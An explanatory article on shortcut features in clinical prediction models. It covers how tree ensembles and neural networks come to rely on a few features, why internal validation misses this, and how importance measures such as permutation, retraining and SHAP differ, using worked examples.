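# Shortcut reliance in clinical prediction models: how a few features come to dominate, and how to detect it

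## What is a shortcut in a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a rule, now usually a computer program, that calculates a probability from recorded facts about a patient. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, for example that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death in hospital, sepsis or readmission. Clinicians use these estimates to decide whom to examine first, whom to move to intensive care and whom to send home. Traditionally, the models were regression equations. Many newer ones use machine learning and can draw on hundreds of entries from the electronic health record, and the training algorithm determines how much each entry affects the estimate.

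A shortcut in a clinical prediction model is a feature that predicts the outcome for reasons only loosely connected with the patient's body. Examples include the ward, the machine that took the scan, and the number of tests a worried doctor ordered. Hospital records contain many such features, and a model learns to use whatever predicts the outcome in the records it is trained on. A model that relies on shortcuts can look very accurate in development and fail at another hospital.

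### Training, testing and trees

Developers train a clinical prediction model on past patients, each with a set of features (such as age, lactate level and number of tests ordered) and a known outcome. The algorithm searches for the rule whose predictions come closest to those outcomes. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* why developers should not test the model on the same patients. A flexible algorithm can nearly memorise them, so its error on them is very small even though it predicts poorly for new patients. This is called overfitting. Developers therefore hold some patients back for testing. They may train on two thirds of the patients and test on the rest, or use cross-validation, for example by splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part once. Internal validation uses test patients from the same population as the training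 data, while external validation uses patients from another place, period or kind of clinic.

Many models for tabular hospital data consist of decision trees. A tree splits the patients into two groups by one feature, then keeps splitting each group until a stopping rule applies. At every step, the algorithm tries all features and cut-offs and keeps the pair that gives the smallest prediction error in the two new groups, without considering later splits. Wright and colleagues grow such a tree on 270 patients with 13 features, 44% of whom have heart disease. The first split uses a thallium stress test, a scan of the heart's blood supply. Heart disease is present in 22% of patients with a normal result and 74% of the others, so this one feature already separates much of the high-risk group from the low-risk group.

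A single decision tree is unstable, because a slightly different sample of patients can produce a very different tree. Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the patients, considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting, of which XGBoost is a popular version, grows small trees one after another, fits each new tree to the remaining errors, and adds it with a reduced weight. Both kinds of ensemble can rely heavily on a few strong features, and neither one's training objective takes into account why a feature predicts the outcome.

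### What AUROC and calibration measure

Reports of how well a model works mostly use two measures, AUROC and calibration. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

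A model can rank patients well but estimate their risks badly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91, yet 23% more of the tumours were malignant than its risks implied. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the patients, so dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then appear safe.

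Calibration has four levels of strictness. The first requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall frequency of the outcome. The second also requires that the predicted risks be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. The third requires that they match the observed frequency at every level of risk. The fourth requires a match for every combination of feature values, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable. They add that neither good ranking nor good calibration shows that doctors will make better decisions with the model. Showing this requires a further measure, such as net benefit, which weighs the patients the model correctly flags against the false alarms.

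The more important omission here is that the AUROC and the usual calibration plot don't use the features. Both are calculated only from the predicted risks and the outcomes. If two models agree on every patient's risk, they get the same AUROC and the same calibration plot, even if one derives the risk from blood pressure and the other from the bed number.

### A causal definition, and four hospitals

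*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines a shortcut using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Two variables are statistically associated when an open path connects them. A path through a common cause is open unless the analyst holds that cause fixed. Holding a common effect fixed, for instance by studying only admitted patients, opens a path that is otherwise closed.

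Their example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Four hospitals supply the training images, and the developers want to use the model in those four and in others. Three properties of an X-ray show the three possible cases:

- *Lung opacity.* The infection changes the lungs, and the change appears as opacity. This path exists in every hospital, so opacity is a sound feature.
- *The hospital's watermark.* Some of the four hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each stamps its own mark in the corner of the image. Infection influences which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark. That path is open in the training data and absent in a fifth hospital with a different mark or none. The watermark is a shortcut.
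- *The number of ribs.* No open path connects it with the infection. It may correlate with COVID-19 by chance in a small sample, but with enough data the model will discard it.

A shortcut is a feature with at least one open path to the outcome that does not carry over from the training setting to the settings of use. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on where and when the model is used. If the developers used the model only in the original four hospitals, and admissions there never changed, the watermark would be a legitimate predictor. The training data alone cannot show which feature is a shortcut, since opacity and watermark both predict the disease there. Someone also has to know how the images were produced. Bellamy and colleagues recommend removing known shortcuts before training, here by cropping the watermarks, but concede that others are harder to find because scanners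 from different manufacturers leave traces in an image that no human eye can detect.

A feature can be a shortcut without being caused by the disease. It may share a cause with the outcome in one setting but not in another. If doctors at the training hospital measure lactate only in patients who look ill, having a lactate result predicts death there, but it predicts nothing at a hospital that measures everyone's lactate. The feature may also affect the outcome itself, but only locally, as when one understaffed ward puts its patients at risk. "Non-causal feature" is therefore a poor summary of the definition, though Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) use it in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They note that the field has no agreed formal definition and offer their own, under which almost any classifier that makes some errors has a shortcut. Their definition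 may suit a theory of training, but it is too broad for a hospital that has to decide which of its models to distrust.

The weak point of the causal definition is that Bellamy and colleagues call paths that carry over "conserved" but give no quantitative test for this. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024) partly addresses this for one common change, a different mix of patients. In diagnosis, a model predicts a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram. Heart attacks are more frequent among patients at a cardiac centre than at a general practice, but they produce the same signs in both. The AUROC therefore stays the same, while the risk associated with a given set of signs changes and calibration worsens. In prognosis, a model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a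 future heart attack from present age and cholesterol. Two patients with the same features have the same risk at any clinic, so calibration holds, but a clinic with a different spread of ages will have a different AUROC.

The link between a feature and the outcome can stay the same at a new hospital while either AUROC or calibration changes, so a lower AUROC there does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. The watermark is a worse case because the hospital itself determines the feature, so both measures can change. Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. However, only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the review had no calibration figures to test what the theory predicts about calibration.

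### Three faults and one patient

Shortcuts are easy to confuse with two other complaints about clinical models. In an invented example, a woman of 38 with no chronic illness had a bowel operation two days ago. During the night she develops three signs that she is in danger: her breathing rate climbs from 16 to 28 a minute, her systolic blood pressure falls from 120 to 92, and her lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, goes from 1.1 to 4.8 mmol/L.

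Suppose the hospital's model uses only breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Her predicted risk rises because two of the four have changed. The model loses some accuracy by not including lactate, but its four features would mean much the same in another hospital. Here, the lost accuracy is the only harm from using few features.

Suppose a model has 300 features but owes most of its accuracy to the bed number, because nurses at the training hospital put the sickest patients next to their station. A patient at the far end of the corridor then gets a low predicted risk because of where her bed is. In a hospital with a different floor plan, the bed number would carry no information about risk. The model's reliance on bed number is a shortcut, even though the model has 299 other features.

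Or suppose the model relies on age and chronic disease. Older and sicker people die more often in every hospital, so these links are about as durable as any in medicine, and age is not a shortcut by the causal definition. But the patient's predicted risk was 1% in the evening and is still 1% at four in the morning. The model has her lactate among its inputs but fails to respond to it, even though it matters. Its AUROC may still be respectable, because most of the patients who die are old.

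One model can have all three faults, which is perhaps why people confuse them, but they need different repairs. Deleting the bed number from a model's inputs would not make the model respond to lactate. The bed number would also remain uninformative elsewhere, even if the model had a hundred more inputs.

### Why the number of features settles little

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, supplemental oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness, and a nurse can calculate it on paper. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well NEWS and five other scores predicted transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours, using 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.808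 for the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available proprietary AI score. At the high-risk alarm level, the median warning time was eight hours for NEWS and one hour for the Epic index.

A short score like NEWS can outperform the Epic index because its designers chose signs that change as the body fails, in any hospital. The comparison does not show that the Epic index relies on shortcuts, since a model can lose to NEWS for many reasons. It also does not show that shorter scores are better, since eCART, a gradient-boosted model, beat both with 0.895. An X-ray model may take a million pixels as input and still get its accuracy from a watermark in one corner.

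### Why held-out patients from the same hospital cannot reveal a shortcut

Put some invented numbers on the four hospitals. Each contributes 100 X-rays. At hospital A 60 of the 100 patients have COVID-19, and at each of the others 10 do. Now take the worst model imaginable, one that checks for hospital A's watermark and nothing else, and returns 60% if the mark is there and 10% if it is not. The mark appears on 60 of the 90 infected patients' images (67%) and on 40 of the 310 others (13%), which works out, with ties counted as half, at

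AUROC = 0.5 + (0.67 − 0.13) / 2 = 0.77.

Testing the model on a randomly held-out third of the patients will give about the same result. Calibration will also look perfect, because 60% of the patients with a predicted risk of 60% are infected. At a fifth hospital without watermarks, the model predicts a 10% risk for every patient, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A random split protects against overfitting because chance patterns differ between the two parts of the data. It doesn't protect against a shortcut, because admissions and watermarks produced the same pattern in both parts. A larger dataset from the same four hospitals would not expose it either. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) make the same point about cross-validation in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*. They also measured how models performed at another institution. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for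 a chest X-ray model, from 0.99 to 0.64 for a COVID-19 model, and from 0.72 to 0.58 for a model predicting readmission from discharge summaries.

Part of such a fall could come from a different mix of patients, but a second experiment makes it less likely that this explains all of it. Ong Ly and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each image, the time points of each recording, and the words and letters of each text until no expert could read them, then trained new models on the scrambled data. Scrambling destroys the medically meaningful structure, so these models should have scored 0.5 if the data carried no hidden traces of how each hospital collected them. They averaged 0.73 on scrambled data from the source and 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere, so they had learned patterns that were predictive at the source but almost useless elsewhere. The experiments covered neural networks on images,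 signals and text, so the size of the effect may differ for tree ensembles on tabular records, but the argument about random splits applies to any model.

External validation, which tests a model at another hospital, exposes a shortcut only if the link it relies on differs between the two hospitals. If doctors at both order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, the order predicts sepsis at both. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a good external score therefore doesn't show whether the model would work before anyone suspects sepsis.

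## Why do tree ensembles and other classifiers come to rely on a few features?

Training algorithms choose features by how much they reduce the error across all training patients. A feature that slightly improves predictions for thousands of patients can therefore be chosen over one that identifies fifty patients in serious danger. Once a model has a few strong features, others that overlap with them reduce the error little further. Both effects lead the model to rely on a few features, whether or not those features are medically sound.

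### Greedy splitting and a rare danger sign

A tree algorithm needs a number for how mixed a group of patients is. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual choice is the Gini impurity. If a share p of the group dies, it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

G is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when exactly half die. For every feature and cut-off it tries, the algorithm calculates G in the two resulting groups and averages the two values, weighting each by the number of patients in its group. It subtracts that average from the G of the undivided group to get the gain. The algorithm then chooses the split with the largest gain. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it takes the best immediate step and never revises it.

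Now take 10,000 invented patients, of whom 10% die, so that G = 0.18. Splitting them by age gives two equal halves, with 15% mortality among the older patients and 5% among the younger:

gain = 0.18 − (0.5 × 0.255 + 0.5 × 0.095) = 0.005.

Fifty of the same patients have severe low blood sugar, and 20 of those 50 die. Splitting them off leaves 9,950 patients with a mortality of 9.8%:

gain = 0.18 − (0.005 × 0.480 + 0.995 × 0.1776) ≈ 0.0009.

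Severe low blood sugar quadruples the risk of death, yet splitting on it yields less than a fifth of the gain from splitting on age. The gain can be written as 2w(1 − w)d², where w is the share of patients on one side of the split and d is the difference in mortality between the sides. The gain for severe low blood sugar is small because w is only 0.005, even though d is large. For it to exceed the gain for age, 41 of the 50 patients with severe low blood sugar would have to die, or about 270 patients would have to have it at 40% mortality.

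If a tree splits these patients off, it gives them the correct risk of 40%, even though the gain is small. Tree packages usually calculate a feature's importance by adding up the gains of all its splits, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) explain in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, so low blood sugar would rank low even in a model that handled it perfectly. The more serious problem is that the tree may never make the split, and three common settings make it less likely to.

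Limited depth is one reason trees rely on a few features. A tree three levels deep has at most seven splits. If 50 patients share a rare feature and the tree first splits on age, perhaps 25 end up in each branch, and the tree needs a separate split in each branch to pick them out. Every further split on a common feature divides them further.

A minimum leaf size can rule out the split. If every leaf, or final group, must contain at least 100 patients, the best available split loosens the blood sugar cut-off to include 50 more patients, whose mortality is an ordinary 10%. The gain falls by half, to about 0.00045, and all 100 patients get a predicted risk of 25%. XGBoost is stricter than its setting suggests because, for yes-or-no outcomes, it measures leaf size as the sum of p(1 − p) over the patients in the leaf, where p is each patient's current predicted risk. At a predicted risk of 10%,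 the sum for 50 patients is only 4.5, so a minimum of 5 would rule out the split.

With early stopping, developers stop adding trees when the error on a set of validation patients no longer falls. Among 2,000 validation patients, about ten would have severe low blood sugar, and about four of those ten would die. One death more or less can hide whatever the model gains by recognising this sign, so training may stop before the model has learned it.

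Developers have good reasons for these settings. If 20 of 50 patients die, the true mortality could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%, and a tree free to isolate every small group would mostly isolate chance patterns. But the settings depend only on the number of patients, so they can suppress a rare sign that every doctor knows to be dangerous along with the coincidences. This is one way a mortality model can end up predicting nearly the same risk when a patient's blood sugar collapses.

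### Boosting and the first-mover hypothesis

Gradient boosting can still pick up the rare sign in later trees. The model might start by predicting a 10% risk for everyone. The residual, meaning the outcome minus the predicted risk, is then 0.9 for each patient who died and −0.1 for each survivor. Each new tree fits the current residuals and is added to the model with a reduced weight, called the step size or learning rate. As the trees account for the difference in risk between old and young patients, the gain from splitting on age shrinks. The residuals of the 50 patients with low blood sugar still average about 0.3, so splitting on low blood sugar eventually becomes the best option, if the leaf size permits it and training goes on long enough.

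When several features overlap, boosting may come to rely mostly on one of them. The radius, perimeter and area of a tumour measure almost the same thing, so tiny numerical differences determine which one is chosen at any split. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the feature that happens to be chosen first keeps an advantage. Its first split removes part of the signal that the whole group shares, which makes every feature in the group less useful for the next tree. They hypothesise that the first feature loses slightly less than the others, and that this lead compounds over hundreds of trees.

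For a clinical model, the consequences depend on which features are in the group. If the model relies on radius instead of perimeter, little is lost except an accurate picture of which features matter. But if the group consists of the lactate level and the number of times doctors measured lactate, chance early in training could lead the model to favor the number of measurements, which reflects the hospital's habits.

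Caraker and colleagues tested this directly on simulated data with a group of five features, each correlated at 0.9 with the others and all equally important by construction. They measured concentration as the largest importance in the group divided by the group's total, so an even split gives 0.20. Over 50 repetitions, concentration in a single boosted model rose steadily as they added trees. It stayed flat when they trained many models independently, with the same total number of trees, and averaged their importances.

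They attribute the gap between the two curves solely to each tree's dependence on the previous ones, which seems too strong a conclusion. Averaging over independent models cancels any arbitrary preference, whatever produced it, so we would expect a flat curve under rival explanations too. The rising curve is better evidence, though a model with more trees also fits more noise.

The same difficulty affects their larger comparison, in which a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible importances of the nine methods tested. Within groups of features, the spread of importance relative to its mean rose from 0.170 when the features were uncorrelated to 0.277 at a correlation of 0.95. The direction matches the prediction, but the large model was also the least accurate of the four they followed across all correlations, with a typical error of 0.733 at a correlation of 0.9,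 against 0.613 for an ordinary tuned model. Overfitting may therefore explain some of the unevenness in its importances.

### A toy case in which moving first is a disadvantage

We can check the argument by hand if we replace the trees with straight lines. Let A and B be two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, let the outcome be y = A + B, and let the step size be 0.1. At each step, the algorithm picks the feature with the larger covariance (a measure of how closely two quantities vary together) with the residual, then fits a line that predicts the residual from that feature.

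At the start the covariance is 1.9 for both features. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of A. The fitted slope is 1.9, so the model becomes 0.1 × 1.9 × A = 0.19A, and the residual is y − 0.19A. Then:

- covariance of the residual with A = 1.9 − 0.19 = 1.710;
- covariance of the residual with B = 1.9 − 0.9 × 0.19 = 1.729.

The next step therefore updates B. A step on A reduces A's covariance by the full amount of the step and B's by only 90% of that, so the feature updated first then has the smaller covariance. The first four steps update A, B, B and A, giving coefficients of 0.331 and 0.329, so in this case boosting divides the credit almost equally.

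Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix F that linear boosting on two equal features alternates between them and produces no net concentration. Their example uses a different target, y = A plus noise, with B merely correlated with A. After one step on A, the gain from A is 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 times the gain from B, which they call the seed of the bias. But the ratio was already 1.23 before the first step, because A causes y and B is only correlated with A. The example therefore shows that boosting favors a cause over its correlate, but not that a feature benefits from being chosen first.

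So the case for first-mover bias has to rest on how trees differ from linear models, and Appendix F lists three differences. Trees split at thresholds, so their gains do not even out as neatly as linear ones. In a deeper tree, the feature at the top affects which features are useful further down. And when each tree can use only a random subset of the features, one feature may by chance get a few more early splits, giving it an advantage that then grows. All three are plausible, but the paper does not remove them one at a time to see which matters. The third is also in tension with the paper's introduction, which says that random feature subsets weaken the bias.

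Some measurements in a companion paper by the same three researchers, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), help a little. There they derive a formula for how lopsided a boosted model should become: the first feature in a group should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as any other, where ρ is the correlation. At 0.9 this is 5.26. The derivation is computer-checked, but the split counts enter it as an assumption, so the formula is only as good as that assumption. They then counted splits in real XGBoost models, with 100 trees and two groups of five features:

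| Tree depth | Ratio at correlation 0.3 | Ratio at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |

Some concentration occurs at every depth, even in trees with a single split, so the influence of the top of a tree on its lower levels cannot be the whole cause. But the ratios are far below the formula's values when features are highly correlated, and in the deepest trees most of the imbalance is present even when the features are only weakly related. The experiments also used a step size of 1.0, whereas the models in the same researchers' other paper used 0.01 to 0.3.

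In the simulations, boosted trees favoured some members of a correlated group without good reason, and this bias tended to grow with the correlation and the number of trees. It remains a hypothesis that the first choice causes the bias. Caraker and colleagues confine their strongest claims to linear relationships with high correlation, and this work included no tests on hospital records.

### Random forests, column subsampling and lasso

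A random forest grows each tree separately instead of fitting it to the residuals of earlier trees, so a feature's early advantage cannot grow from tree to tree. It also considers only a random subset of features at each split, which spreads the splits across more features. With 25 features and five candidates per split, the strongest feature is unavailable at 80% of splits, so the tree must use another. Two features of similar strength therefore get similar numbers of splits. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio of these numbers approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

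In the linear simulations at a correlation of 0.9, the forest's importance rankings were about as reproducible between runs as rankings averaged over many boosted models. However, the forest was less accurate, with a typical error of 0.957 against 0.591 for the averaged boosted models, and its five top-ranked features were much less consistent between runs.

Column subsampling, which offers each boosted tree a random share of the features, similarly makes it harder for one feature to dominate, since that feature is absent from many trees. But it doesn't remove the problem. The model with 15,000 trees gave each tree only 10% to 50% of the features, and at every correlation its importances were still the most uneven of the four methods compared.

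Neither method helps much with the patient who has low blood sugar. Random candidate sets help features that score just below a stronger one. A rare sign scores below nearly every other feature, so it gets a split only when the random set includes it and leaves out all the stronger features. Spreading reliance across more features also doesn't make it sounder, since a forest that divides its splits evenly between the lactate level and the number of lactate tests still uses the number of tests.

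Lasso regression, which many clinical models use, penalizes the total size of the coefficients, and this drives many of them to exactly zero. *The Attribution Impossibility* treats lasso as keeping only one feature from each correlated group. This is roughly what happens when the features are near-duplicates, but lasso will keep several if each adds information the others lack.

### Why neural networks prefer simple features

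Neural networks combine all their inputs through adjustable weights instead of choosing features one by one. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in small steps that reduce the error. Even so, a network can come to rely on a single feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known explanation of why.

A feature's simplicity can be measured by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. If higher lactate always means higher risk, one cut-off is enough. Blood sugar is dangerous when it is very low or very high, so it needs two cut-offs and counts as more complex.

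Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and data with d inputs. A single cut-off on one input separates the two classes. A second input separates them equally well but needs two cut-offs, because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. The remaining inputs are noise. They prove that after a few rounds of gradient descent the network classifies almost perfectly, and that its weights on the simple input are roughly √d times as large as those on the complex one. The weights on the complex input hardly move from their random starting values.

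*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains the core of the proof, which is that training keeps pushing the simple feature's weights in the same direction, while its push on the complex feature's weights fluctuates. With blood sugar, the weight change needed for patients with high values would undo the one needed for patients with low values. By the time the network could learn the complex feature, the simple one has already brought the error close to zero, leaving little to correct.

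Shah and colleagues then ran experiments to see how far the preference goes:

- They gave networks one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive. Scrambling the 249 complex features changed nothing, while scrambling the simple one reduced the network to guessing.
- They stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly from the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of those networks could reach 95.4% from photographs alone.
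- They made the simple feature only 95% accurate and left the complex ones at 100%. The networks stayed with the simple feature and got about 95% of the test cases right. Once the simple feature was gone, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

The third experiment is the most troubling for medicine because the networks had enough capacity and data to learn the better features, but the presence of an easier one kept them from doing so. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, since they all relied on the same feature. Shah and colleagues suggest that shortcuts in real data are often the simple features. A hospital's watermark would fit this explanation, since it is much easier to recognise than a change in the lungs. However, the explanation is a conjecture, and most of their evidence comes from data they built to have this structure.

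Later work both supports and limits this finding. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) showed in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that networks trained on real photographs also depend on only a few combinations of their inputs. They made the resulting classifiers more resistant to noise by training successive models on features that earlier ones had not used. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, altered gradient descent and obtained networks that did pick up the photograph in the stacked pictures. On a more practical image task, however, ensembles trained this way did no better than ordinary ones. Gradient descent may not be the only cause of the bias. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* points to evidence that training methods without gradients also favour simple solutions, perhaps because far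 more settings of the weights produce them.

The most useful qualification concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest total description of its training data. The cost of a solution is

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N the number of training examples, and D the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. With few examples, L dominates and the simple solution wins. Suppose a sound but complex feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut and saves 0.1 bits per patient. The network should switch to it at around 20,000 patients.

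One experiment tested predictions of how much training data it takes for a network to switch from one feature to another. The networks were trained to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, in images where the digit's colour also predicted the answer. With little data they used colour, and with more they used shape. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

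In a second version of the task, each image carried one of many small watermarks that identified its source. The watermarks predicted the answer better than the digit did, but the network had to memorise them one by one. Networks relied most on the digit's shape when they had an intermediate amount of data, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. As a dataset grows, a model can therefore stop relying on a crude shortcut and later start relying on a subtler one. The theory assumes that each candidate solution uses separate features, but real networks blend them, so in practice the switches are gradual.

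### Stable features that a model leaves unused

A controlled study from outside medicine suggests that models can rely on shortcuts even when better information is available. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks to predict which of two search programs would do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models had 59 features describing each function, calculated from its values at 500 sampled points.

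Both search programs only compare which of two points has the lower value, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order doesn't change how the programs behave. Stretching leaves 36 of the 59 features unchanged and changes the other 23. Tanaka and colleagues trained their models on 2,400 ordinary functions and tested them on 240 others, before and after stretching. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

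| Model | All 59 features, before | All 59 features, after | 36 stable features, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The drop in performance after stretching can only come from the 23 features that changed, because the right answers and the 36 stable features stayed the same. When a clinical model does worse at a new hospital, by contrast, the patients may also be different. All the models had access to the stable features, and they would have done better on the stretched functions if they had used only those.

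Adding better features did not solve the problem. Tanaka and colleagues recalculated the features from the ranks of the values, which stretching cannot affect. Forests and XGBoost models trained only on these rank-based features scored about 0.6 after stretching, but they scored 0.16 and 0.18 when trained on the original features as well. Adding stretched copies of the training functions did help, as it made the unstable features less predictive during training. On new kinds of stretching, this roughly doubled the scores of the models that used only the original features, from about 0.25 to about 0.5.

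An algorithm trained only to reduce error on the ordinary functions should use the unstable features, because they raised R² there from about 0.4 to 0.83. The test is also harsher than most changes a hospital would undergo, since it targets exactly those features, and it covers only one pair of programs on 24 families of functions. When Tanaka and colleagues accounted for the choice of families, the neural network's fall remained clear, but its disadvantage against the stable features alone became uncertain. The comparison of the mixed and rank-based features is worrying for clinical developers, because adding lactate to a model that already uses the number of lactate tests does not guarantee that the model will rely on lactate.

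## How is a model's reliance on each feature measured, and when do the measures mislead?

To find out whether a model relies on the lactate level or on the number of lactate tests, developers calculate an importance score for each feature, usually with split gain, permutation importance, removal with retraining, or SHAP values. Papers tend to call all of these "feature importance", but they measure different things and can give very different results for the same model when features are correlated.

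### Split gain, shuffling, removal and SHAP values

Split gain, the sum of the gains from all of a feature's splits, requires no extra computation because the algorithm calculates the gains during training. It measures how much a feature helped while the trees were growing, which can differ from how much the finished model depends on it. Lundberg and Lee use two small trees to show that a feature's split gain and the model's dependence on it can move in opposite directions.

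To put numbers on their example, suppose a tree predicts a score of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and a quarter of the patients have each combination of the two signs. The tree splits on fever first, which lowers the mean squared error by 400 (its gain), and then on cough, for a gain of 800. If the tree also adds 10 points for every patient with a cough, cough becomes the best first split, with a gain of 625, and fever comes second, with a gain of 800. Cough now has a larger effect on the score, but its gain has fallen from 800 to 625 because gain credits the effect of the combination to the later split.

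Permutation importance starts from a finished model. The developer shuffles one feature's values among the patients, leaves everything else alone, and records how much worse the predictions become:

permutation importance = error with the feature shuffled − error with the original data.

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a trained model loses when a feature's values are shuffled across patients, so that the feature no longer carries information. For a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature with coefficient β increases the expected squared error per patient by 2β² times the feature's variance. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses this result as a benchmark for judging the method on other models.

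Removal with retraining deletes the feature and trains a new model without it. Statisticians call it LOCO, for "leave one covariate out":

LOCO importance = error of the model trained without the feature − error of the model trained with all features.

Retraining a model without a feature estimates how much accuracy a hospital would lose if it stopped recording that feature and relied on the others. *Feature Importance* (2023) distinguishes this kind of question, about the process that generated the data, from questions about one fitted model. Retraining for every feature is slow, and the usual method also needs patients held back for testing. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) avoids the need for held-back patients by estimating the importance from an ensemble that is already trained.

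SHAP values divide up a single patient's prediction. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in all, the SHAP value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In words, the features become known one at a time, j gets the change in the expected prediction when its turn comes, and the SHAP value is the average of that change over all possible orders. A patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. For a ranking of features across all patients, developers usually take the mean of the absolute values.

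SHAP values avoid the fault in the fever example. For a patient with both signs, SHAP assigns cough 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second. Making a model depend more on a feature never lowers that feature's SHAP value, a property Lundberg and Lee call consistency.

### One correlated pair, measured four ways

The toy case from the discussion of boosting shows how much the measures can differ. Features A and B, which could be lactate measured in arterial and venous blood, each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The outcome is A + B plus unpredictable noise. The model again uses linear fits instead of trees, so "split gain" here means the drop in squared error from adding each feature to the model, A first and then B.

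Two models do almost equally well. One predicts A + B, and the other uses only A and predicts 1.9A. The second model's mean squared error is higher by 0.19, compared with the variance of 3.8 that the two features can explain together. SHAP values depend on the patient, so the table gives them for a patient with A = B = 1. SHAP has two versions, which treat unknown features differently.

| Measure | A + B: importance of A | A + B: importance of B | 1.9A: importance of A | 1.9A: importance of B |
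|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split gain | 3.61 | 0.19 | 3.61 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 7.22 | 0 |
| Removal with retraining | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, interventional | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| SHAP, observational | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.86 |

For the model that uses both features equally, A's split gain is nineteen times B's only because A came first. Permutation importance is high for both, since shuffling either one removes more than half of what the model explains. Removal with retraining gives both an importance near 0, because each can replace the other. For the model that uses only A, removal gives A an importance of 0, assuming the algorithm would switch to B.

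All of these figures are calculated correctly, but they suit different decisions. The removal figure is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to keep taking arterial samples. If the hospital is instead worried that its arterial analyser will break down tonight, it needs to know how the current model behaves when A is wrong, and the removal figure would dangerously understate the risk.

### Shuffling can create impossible patients

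Permutation importance can also mislead because shuffling one feature separately from related ones can create physically impossible patients. If a developer shuffles systolic blood pressure but not diastolic, some patients end up with a systolic pressure of 90 and a diastolic pressure of 100. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's predictions for them depend on how the algorithm extrapolates.

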